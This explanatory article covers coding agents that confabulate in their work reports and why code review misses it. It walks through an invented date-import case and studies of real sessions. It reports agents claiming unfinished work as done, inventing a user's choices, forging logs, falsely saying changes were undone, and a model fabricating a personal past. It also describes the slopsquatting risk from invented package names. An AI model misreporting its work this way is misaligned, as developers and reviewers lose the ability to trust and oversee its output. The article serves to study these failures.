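# Why AI agents produce plausible but wrong output, and how it gets past code review

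## How coding agents work and how people review their output

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out written requests for software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and finishes with a message about what it did. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, add features and write tests, and often leave them to work unattended. A person then reviews the result and decides whether it goes into the product. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, an agent takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, where many software teams keep their code. That figure counts only agents that act as reviewers, not those that write the code.

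### From language model to agent

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token from the tokens before it, a stage called pretraining. A token is a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. To produce an answer, the model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It can pick a less probable token, which is one reason the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often this happens.

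The model uses this same procedure whether a token repeats something in the input or is merely plausible. If it outputs "the invoice is dated 3 April", it generated the date the same way whether or not the invoice was in the text.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters, including the model's own output. The model has no access to a file that isn't in the window, though it may have learned from similar files in training. Even with a large window, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot.

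A model alone can only output text, so it relies on software called a harness to open files and run programs. The model and harness together make up the agent. In an example from UT Austin course slides, Claude Code is the harness and Claude Fable 5 is the model. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against its rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop that OpenAI's agent Codex works in. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do one thing, such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.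 The cycle can repeat hundreds of times and stops when the model outputs a message without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, which all pass. It ends with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This message matches the test results, but the loop would have ended the same way if it hadn't, because the harness stops at any message without a tool call. The software gives a run that ends this way the status "success", which distinguishes it from runs that crashed or hit a spending limit but doesn't show whether the fix was correct.

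When a long run outgrows the context window, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost. An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that starts with a fresh conversation. The first agent receives only the subagent's final message and continues without having seen the files and results behind it.

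### The transcript and the work report

A run's transcript is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

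Instead of reading transcripts from end to end, most people read the work report, which is the agent's own account of what it did and found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their main source on what has changed. Agents that resume the work later also rely on such records. Yet the model generates the report token by token, like all its other output. The harness does not compile it from the transcript.

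One real session that Yang and colleagues examined illustrates the difference. A user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables, and wrote that the tables would now exist before the rest of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every database command it received because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it had no basis for saying that the change solved the problem.

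### Post-training and graders

A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model produces answers or whole runs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, but for code it is usually a set of tests. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi does this. The model attempts each task 16 times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. An attempt's training weight is its score minus the average of the 16 scores. If 4 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.

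All passing attempts therefore count the same, whether the repair was clean or full of needless changes, so Dong and colleagues add a second, model-based grader that compares the passing attempts and ranks them. The score comes from the final code, but the weight applies to all the text the model generated during the attempt. The agent also commonly works without seeing how it will be graded. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), for example, the agent gets the specification but neither the tests that grade the requested behaviour nor a reference solution, and must produce any evidence of correctness itself.

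### What a reviewer sees and checks

Google's published account of its engineering practice defines code review, which is older than AI agents, as a process in which someone other than the author reviews code, often before it enters the shared project. The reviewer works from a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. The reviewer comments and the author revises until the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The mark means that a second engineer vouches that the code is understandable and "does what the author claims it does". Reviewers also look for sound design, proper testing and possible bugs, but they judge the code partly against the author's claim, which is written by a language model when the author is an agent.

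Teams on GitHub conduct this exchange in a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a project. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes one tab for the description and discussion, another for the diff, and another for the results of automated checks. None of the standard tabs shows the agent's transcript. Agents commonly write the description as well as the code.

Most of the automated checks are tests. An automated test is a small piece of code that feeds a known input to part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. Bender's *Testing Overview* gives the example of a calculator that must return −3 when it subtracts 5 from 2. Many teams have a server run all their tests whenever somebody submits code. This is part of continuous integration, the practice of adding code to the shared project in small, frequent steps. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, this practice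 reveals errors sooner and leaves less code to search for their source. Tests also save reviewers work. Bender notes that a reviewer can confirm that each case has a passing test instead of tediously tracing each case through the code by hand. This check is reliable only if the expected results in the tests are correct.

*Review output from Copilot*, GitHub's formal guidance on its own coding agent, asks people to review the agent's pull requests as thoroughly as any other contribution. If a project requires approval, the person Copilot asks for a review cannot give it alone; someone else must approve too. GitHub also expects human reviewers to contribute knowledge the agent lacks, such as past incidents, odd cases the team has learned about, and operating constraints that nobody wrote down in the project.

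### A date import, from request to merge

This example is invented, but each step is ordinary. A small firm sells invoicing software that loads customers' records from spreadsheet files. A new customer's file won't load, so a developer tells a coding agent, "The date import fails for our new customer. Please fix it." The customer is British and writes dates with the day before the month. Neither the request nor any file in the project mentions this.

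The agent runs the import on a three-row sample that someone saved in the project, and gets an error about an unrecognised date, 03/04/2026. It opens the importer and finds that the program accepts only dates that begin with the year, such as 2026-04-03. Up to here, every step rests on something that a tool returned. But 03/04/2026 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and the other dates in the sample, 05/06/2026 and 04/02/2026, do not show which order is correct because they are also valid in either order.

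The agent could ask for the one missing fact, since the message that ends a run may be a question to the user, as Bolin mentions. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer who blogs as ezyang observes that an experienced engineer new to a large project begins by reading, asking questions and gathering context, whereas people expect an assistant to get on with the request. Agents normally work with missing facts. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a system that never observes the whole state of its surroundings and acts on an internal estimate of it, and they count incomplete instructions among the causes of error.

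In this run, the agent writes, without asking, that the customer's file uses US-style dates, which the importer does not support. The importer's lack of support is clear from its code, but there is no evidence that the file uses US-style dates, so the diagnosis already contains an unsupported claim.

The agent then adds a rule to the code that reads such dates month first, or day first if the month would be impossible. The fallback looks prudent and lets every valid date in the customer's file load. Suppose the file has one record for each day of a year. The new rule reads 25/04/2026 correctly, since there is no 25th month, but it swaps day and month whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. As a result, 132 of the 365 dates, more than a third, are wrong, and no error appears.

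Next the agent writes a test, with 03/04/2026 as the input and 4 March 2026 as the expected result. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and all the older tests still pass. But the agent based the expected result on the same guess as the code, so the test only checks that the code matches the guess and would pass even if the guess were wrong.

The agent's work report reads: "Fixed the date import. The customer's file uses US-style dates, which the importer now supports. I checked the fix against the customer's data, and all tests pass." The tests do pass, but the "customer's data" was a sample of three rows, and the agent checked only that they loaded. A guess from the diagnosis now appears in the report as a finding. This is an example of how errors from intermediate steps spread and accumulate in an agent's work, a problem Lin and colleagues describe.

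The agent opens a pull request and uses the report as its description. A second developer finds a short diff, a clear explanation, a new test and passing checks. The code does what the agent claims, and she approves it. Three weeks later, the customer asks why the system lists an invoice dated 3 April under 4 March.

Why does an agent confabulate, that is, fill a gap in its information with specific, plausible content and present it as fact? And why does a competent reviewer accept the result when she has the diff, the tests and the description in front of her?

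## What confabulation is and how it differs from lying, hallucination and ordinary bugs

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry, where it describes patients who produce false memories without meaning to deceive. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two such patients. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst, believed that she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. Both beliefs grew out of real working habits, and nothing in the hospital corrected them.

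Moscovitch's chapter *Confabulation* (1995) calls confabulation "honest lying" because the patient typically has no intent to deceive and doesn't know the story is false. Some of the stories are bizarre and easy to detect, but just as often they are coherent and commonplace, so a listener who doesn't know the patient's life can't easily tell that they are false. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients also feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

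*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites evidence that patients do not confabulate every time their memory fails. Asked a question such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?", they say they don't know, as most healthy people would. The old explanation that patients invent memories to cover gaps and avoid embarrassment therefore fails as a general account.

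Schnider proposes instead that the patients cannot tell whether a memory belongs to the present. To test this, he showed people a long series of pictures and asked them to point out any that came up twice. He then ran the same pictures again, so that all of them looked familiar and people had to separate repeats in the current run from memories of the earlier one. Healthy people did this with little effort, and so did patients who had amnesia but did not confabulate. The confabulating patients reported more and more repeats that had not happened. In healthy people, the brain signal linked to this sorting appears after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before they recognise what the memory is about. The patients may be so sure of themselves because the check that failed comes before conscious thought. The wider ability to tell present fact from memory or imagination is often called reality monitoring.

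In 1987 Michael Kopelman, who studied patients with Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory disorder), divided confabulation into two kinds. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and internally coherent. Provoked confabulations are briefer wrong answers to direct questions. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* explains that the provoked kind may come from how normal memory works, since anyone trying to recall something faint partly reconstructs it. Many clinicians still use Kopelman's division, but some doubt that the two kinds are distinct.

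### Kopelman's features as measurements

*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this division to language models. It replaces three clinical features with computable quantities. For confident delivery, it uses token-level entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token. For the story that a patient builds around a false memory, it uses an elaboration ratio. For failed self-monitoring, it uses the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence.

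The researchers applied these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and confabulated on 66%. These confabulations were spontaneous on 29% of the questions and provoked on 37%. Accuracy rose from 3% to 17%, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the model went from mostly refusing to mostly making things up.

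The automatic labels agreed well with 50 labels assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the study tested one very small model on trivia, so its percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. The measures also describe only the output and its probabilities, so they cannot show that anything like a patient's reality monitoring has failed.

### Competing technical definitions

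Computer scientists adopted the word without agreeing on a meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known definition: a confabulation is a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to pick tokens. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. This definition suits the paper's method, which detects errors by asking repeatedly and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. The definition leaves out errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

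Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word in nearly the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They rephrase a question many times and vary the instructions and settings without adding information. If every version gets a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, probably because the model lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. If any version gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, so the sotorasib mistake would not be a confabulation. The label depends on how many versions they try. One more rephrasing can turn a confabulation into an illusion by producing a right answer, but it can never do the reverse. Existing remedies worked far better on illusions, so the distinction has some practical value.

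The name "semantic illusion" comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the same mistake as an example of confabulation.

Both technical definitions work for questions with a fixed right answer, but they aren't much help with the statement "I ran the tests", whose truth depends on what happened in one particular run. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agents, therefore counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent currently observes. In one case, an agent messaging several people about their passwords tries to switch from its conversation with Mike Chen to the one with Mark Johnson, but the click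 fails. The screen still shows Mike's conversation, yet the agent carries on as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike. In another case, an agent answers a colleague's unexpected question with "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had seen.

The reply of "1-2 weeks" is a clear case of confabulation. But the MIRAGE-Bench definition also covers an agent that needlessly repeats a completed step, even though the agent asserts nothing false. It excludes wrong actions caused by ignorance of the software, poor planning, or a context window too small to hold the earlier history.

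Lin and colleagues' survey defines agent hallucinations even more broadly, as "fictitious or erroneous operations" driven by overconfident behaviour. It sorts them into five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation and communication. Examples include leaving out a subtask or doing subtasks in the wrong order. This definition is useful for cataloguing failures, but it is too broad to separate confabulation from an ordinary mistake. Definitions of code hallucination have the same weakness. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, include code that is grammatical but does the wrong thing, which describes most bugs, though they add that only hallucinations involve "confident yet unfounded generation".

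The word "unfounded" is the useful part for judging an agent's work. A claim that fills a gap is a confabulation when the agent presents it as fact without support from the available evidence. The claim doesn't have to vary between runs or even be false. If the customer in the date import had been American, the agent's claim about US-style dates would have been true by luck but still unsupported.

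A bug, by contrast, is a fault in a program, regardless of what anyone said about it. An agent can read the right files, run sensible tests, report the results accurately and still leave a bug that the tests don't cover. Bugs and confabulation often occur together, as they did in the date import.

### A test with three questions

Lying is harder to separate from confabulation, because a liar asserts something while believing it false, and researchers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. It is easier to look for evidence that the model represents a claim as false. An agent's written reasoning might note that two tests failed before the work report states that all of them passed. Researchers can also look for such evidence in the model's internal computations. Three questions then sort most cases:

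1. Did the information the agent had support the claim?
2. Does the agent's own record contradict the claim?
3. Is there evidence that the model represents the claim as false?

If the information the agent had supported a wrong claim, the agent made an ordinary error or somebody misinformed it. If the information did not support the claim, the claim is a confabulation, and a worse one if the transcript contradicts it, because the agent could have got it right. Evidence that the model represents the claim as false points towards deception. The absence of such evidence is only weak evidence against it, since outsiders rarely have access to a model's internals and written reasoning may be incomplete.

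Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that anyone can publish in a public registry and install with a single command. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. A study of 2024 models had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code, a trick called slopsquatting. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware.

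When a model makes up a package name in a single answer without searching a registry, nothing supports the name and no record contradicts it. The study also found no evidence that the models represent the names as false, so this looks like straightforward confabulation. If an agent had already tried to install the package and got a "not found" error, the recommendation would be both unsupported and contradicted by the agent's record.

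The case is hard to classify because all five models invented the same 104 names. More than half are one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials and documentation, which refer to packages by informal names. Errors this regular are hardly arbitrary, so they don't fit the definition by Farquhar and colleagues well. De Boer and colleagues hold that a model with wrong training data is misinformed, not confabulating. That seems right where a tutorial gives the wrong name, but a model that extends a naming habit to a package nobody mentioned has filled a gap, and a reader can't tell from the answer which of the two happened.

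The reviewer can also be wrong. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names that the models had used correctly. They were the names programs use to load real packages, which can differ from the packages' names in the registry.

Suppose an agent asks for a table of 1,200 invoices, the tool returns the first 500, and the agent reports their sum as the total. If the tool's output ends with a note that 700 rows are missing, that note contradicts the agent's claim. If the tool cut the table silently and nothing else revealed its full size, the agent had good reason to think the table was complete, and the wrong total is an ordinary error that began in the tool. A harder case is a table that stops in the middle of a row with no note. The agent then has a sign that something is missing, so its claim to have the full total goes beyond its evidence. The same wrong total may therefore be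 a confabulation or an ordinary error, and a reviewer who sees only the number can't tell which.

When an agent claims to have read a file, the transcript usually shows whether it did. If no call opened the file, the claim is false unless the harness put the file into the prompt or a subagent read it. Showing that the claim was also a lie takes further evidence, such as a statement in the model's reasoning that it skipped the file.

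This case also shows a limit of the clinical comparison. A patient with amnesia cannot consult the missing memory, but an agent normally has the record of its actions in its context window while it writes the report. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation unless compaction has removed that part of the record.

**A model's account of its own reasoning.** Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

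The explanation is false, but nothing in the conversation supports or contradicts it. Only the researchers' measurements revealed the other method. They report no sign that the model represented its account as false. This is the closest of the four cases to clinical confabulation, because the model tells a fluent, conventional story about an event to which it seems to have no access. Asking an agent why it made a change therefore produces more text to check, not a view of the process.

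In the same work, when researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led there. Anthropic calls the first behavior "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt places this between honest error and lying, and under the three questions it would count as confabulation. The calculation may still have happened, however, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

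### Objections to the word

Part of the case for the term "confabulation" is that "hallucination" is inaccurate. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause, whereas a language model has no sensory experiences and is making things up. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid.

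Critics can reply that "confabulation", like "hallucination", is borrowed from human illness. In a patient, the word implies a damaged brain, a personal past and sincere belief, none of which one should assume in a model. Smith and colleagues answer that a precise metaphor need not treat the model as a person, but they also compare language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right, which goes well beyond what their argument needs. De Boer and colleagues more carefully base the similarity on observable behaviour: both patients and models fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story. They call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. The shared behaviour is a sound reason to keep the word as a description of output, but it doesn't justify borrowing a theory of the cause from the human disorder, particularly as gap-filling has failed as a general explanation of that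 disorder.

Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers in which about 40% preferred the plainer word "fabrication". In everyday English, though, people fabricate evidence on purpose, so the word suggests intent before anyone has checked for it.

Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, object that the usual definitions treat confabulation only as a defect. They define it as an impulse to turn the information at hand into a consistent story, and argue that this helps people communicate and make sense of things. That may well be true of fiction or a first draft, but a developer wants an accurate report of whether the tests passed.

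People don't always agree on which outputs are confabulations. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, had three cognitive science students judge 608 responses to prompts designed to provoke confabulation. The students' combined judgements were fairly reliable (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but a single student's were less so (0.61), and some categories were hard to separate in borderline cases. One reviewer's judgement of whether an agent confabulated is therefore weak evidence unless the transcript settles the question.

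The most serious complaint about the word "confabulation" is that it excuses deception. The clinical definition includes "without intent to deceive", so a company that says its agent confabulated seems to clear the agent of lying. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), users shared a personal experience and invited a reasoning model to respond in kind. The model invented a past of its own on about 40% of turns, with claims like "I used to volunteer on a youth crisis line". The researchers call this self-confabulation, but they also call it deceptive in itself, because the model has no past and the user is sharing a real one.

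For this reason, the definition used for agents should leave intent open instead of assuming, as the clinical one does, that there is no intent to deceive. In the invented autobiographies, the false past appeared in the model's written reasoning about as often as in its replies, so the reasoning contained no admission that the story was untrue. But an instruction could stop the model from inventing a past, so it was able to answer without one. Neither fact shows whether the model was lying, and the user was misled either way.

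## How often agents' reports on their own work are wrong or incomplete

Most of the evidence about agents' reports on real work comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. Developers install a tool that logs their sessions and links each one to the code they then saved. The researchers collect the logs that developers publish in public GitHub projects. The collection grew from about 6,000 sessions at its first release in April 2026 to almost 18,000 by September, from more than 700 projects.

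About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. The developers are early adopters willing to publish their sessions, and the collection contains no private company code. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its output on about half of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on about 3% of turns.

A work report can contain false claims, or it can be accurate but leave out what the reader needed to know. Researchers measure these faults differently, and the figures for false claims are easier to interpret.

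### False claims that users caught

Yang and colleagues looked for exchanges in which a user challenged a statement in an agent's work report and the agent then admitted that the statement was inaccurate or unsupported. They began with 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They traced the passages to the original transcripts and kept 395 claims. An agent may admit an error simply because a user objects, so they also checked each claim against the record of the run. They could not settle 56 of the claims from the record. Two authors independently sorted the remaining 339 into eleven subtypes, with fairly good agreement (an average kappa of 0.76).

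| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong quantity | 11 | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items; the folder listing showed 10 |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | It listed a button among seven places that now had a tooltip, but had added only supporting code there |
| | Wrong check result | 21 | It wrote "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run |
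| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | It traced a piece of web page to the wrong component |
| | Wrong object | 13 | It edited a list on the settings page and credited the edit to a different part of the program |
| | Wrong version | 12 | It placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated task success (69.3%) | Incomplete work reported as complete | 110 | It wrote "All changes are in place", but two of the page's input controls still worked the old way |
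| | Unhandled conditions | 71 | It raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised full results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| | Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | It assured the user that a plugin would start after testing it with a stand-in for the real program; the plugin hung |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 | It blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating that component |
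| | Incorrect rule | 17 | It claimed that a tool prints no closing message in trial mode; the user produced a trial run with the message |

Some claims fit more than one subtype, so the counts add up to slightly more than 339.

The largest category, overstated task success, consists of overclaims, in which an agent claims more work or success than its transcript shows. In the database repair described in the opening section, for example, the agent did make the edit, but it reported success without checking that the table-creating routine worked. Listing the tables after a restart would have exposed the fault. Yang and colleagues classify this error as taking an intermediate result as proof.

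In another session, a user asked an agent to bring a pull request up to date. The pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed (uploaded) the result to GitHub and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch, or line of work, in the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request still didn't change. Eventually it found the fork, pushed the work there and confirmed that the pull request now contained it.

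The 225 tests did pass, and the first push did happen. A reviewer could have found plenty of evidence that the agent had done real work, but none that the work had reached the pull request. Many of the other false claims in the collection also accompanied real edits and successful checks, so checking whether the agent had done any work would not have caught them.

Overstated success dominates, perhaps partly because a word like "Done" covers every requirement of a task. A single missed requirement makes it false, whereas a reported count can be wrong in only one way. The way the cases were collected also favours this category. A user who tries a feature learns at once that it still fails, but few users recount files or question an explanation of how an audio component works. The 69.3% is therefore a share of the false claims that users noticed and agents admitted, and the share among all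 false claims may be lower.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, checked each final report against the record of the run instead of relying on complaints. It counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The numbers are small, but they suggest that readers have more reason to check a claim of success than an admission of failure.

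### The cost of correcting a false claim

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after the false report in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. The slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

These figures are a rough guide to how much extra work inaccurate reports caused. They leave out the time users spent reading, testing and typing, so they miss most of the human effort. But they include time spent finishing work the agent should have already done, such as the push to the contributor's fork. That work would have been necessary even after an honest report.

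Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 31% after excluding the first challenge in each case. Broken software also annoys people, so the false report does not account for all of the dissatisfaction.

A false claim can also spread beyond the conversation. In the session with the miscounted to-do items, the wrong total had gone into a file that recorded the project's state. The agent had to correct both the file and its report, and the correction reached the shared project through a later pull request.

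### How common false claims are

To estimate how often reports contain false claims when nobody has complained, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and selected one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier part of the transcript, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%): 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. But most individual claims were sound. Judging by the accuracy scores they publish for FaithDetector, their automatic checker, about one claim in five was unfaithful.

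In a sample of this size, chance alone could move the 37.24% by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Yang and colleagues do not present it as a rate for all of SWE-chat, partly because they took only one report per session, which made each report from a long session less likely to be selected. The total also includes reports with claims they could not confirm or refute, which may make the figure too low.

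The result depends heavily on what counts as unfaithful. Yang and colleagues counted claims that contradicted the record or went beyond it, but they did not count a claim merely because the agent had run no test. In one report, for example, the agent said that an installation command had created a certain file. The agent had never looked for the file, but the command normally creates it, so they accepted the claim, though a stricter annotator might have rejected it.

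Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) set a much higher threshold and found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A language model judged the cases and rated one as severe only if the misconduct was blatant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented the user's choices and recorded them in a file for other agents to treat as final. In a milder case, which Transluce counted as overselling but not as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The 1.8% is compatible with the 37.24% because small overclaims are much more common than flagrant or dangerous ones.

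Tang and colleagues' figure of 22.58% is the share of misalignment episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting, typically a premature claim of success. They define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model searched 20,574 sessions for such episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Of the sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from public logs made with another tool, SpecStory.

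A false report was part of the problem in 22.58% of the episodes in which developers objected to something, or about 3,640 episodes. The share of all sessions that contained a false report could be higher or lower than that. The counted episodes affected at most about 18% of sessions, because some sessions may have had several, but the count omits every false report that a developer believed, ignored or corrected without comment.

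Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of misalignment fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. False reports make up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.7%, against 20.4% in editors), and command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a shift towards command-line sessions in the data.

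Public complaints provide serious examples but no rate, because people file them when something has gone badly wrong and nobody knows how many sessions go smoothly. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of them the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, in 53 it produced forged evidence such as a fake log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work with great confidence. These categories can overlap. In one case, a developer had told an agent only to add code, but it changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. The agent then said that it had restored the file and that a comparison showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

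All these figures also mix older and newer models. Tang and colleagues' sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026, and the SpecStory logs, nearly three-quarters of the total, do not identify the model. Transluce warns that comparing models within SWE-chat is also unreliable, because developers gave them different tasks. Estimates from SWE-chat can also shift as the collection grows. The share of agent-written code that survived into developers' saved work was 44% in the first release and is 59% in the current one. GPT-5.6 Sol's false report in *AgentSWE* shows that newer models can still misreport their work, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they do.

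### What reports leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. Using the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions then available, they split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log of tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken. Its lists matched the logs poorly, with an average score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

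These low scores mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a four-claim report could cover at most 7% of a 59-action session. Even "I updated all twelve files" would count as covering one action. A developer does not need to read about every file the agent opened, so the figure of one in eleven does not show that anything important was missing.

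Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether an agent that abandons its plan reports what it did or what it had planned to do. For example, an agent might say that it will read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never run them. The researchers turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute". They then calculated the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan.

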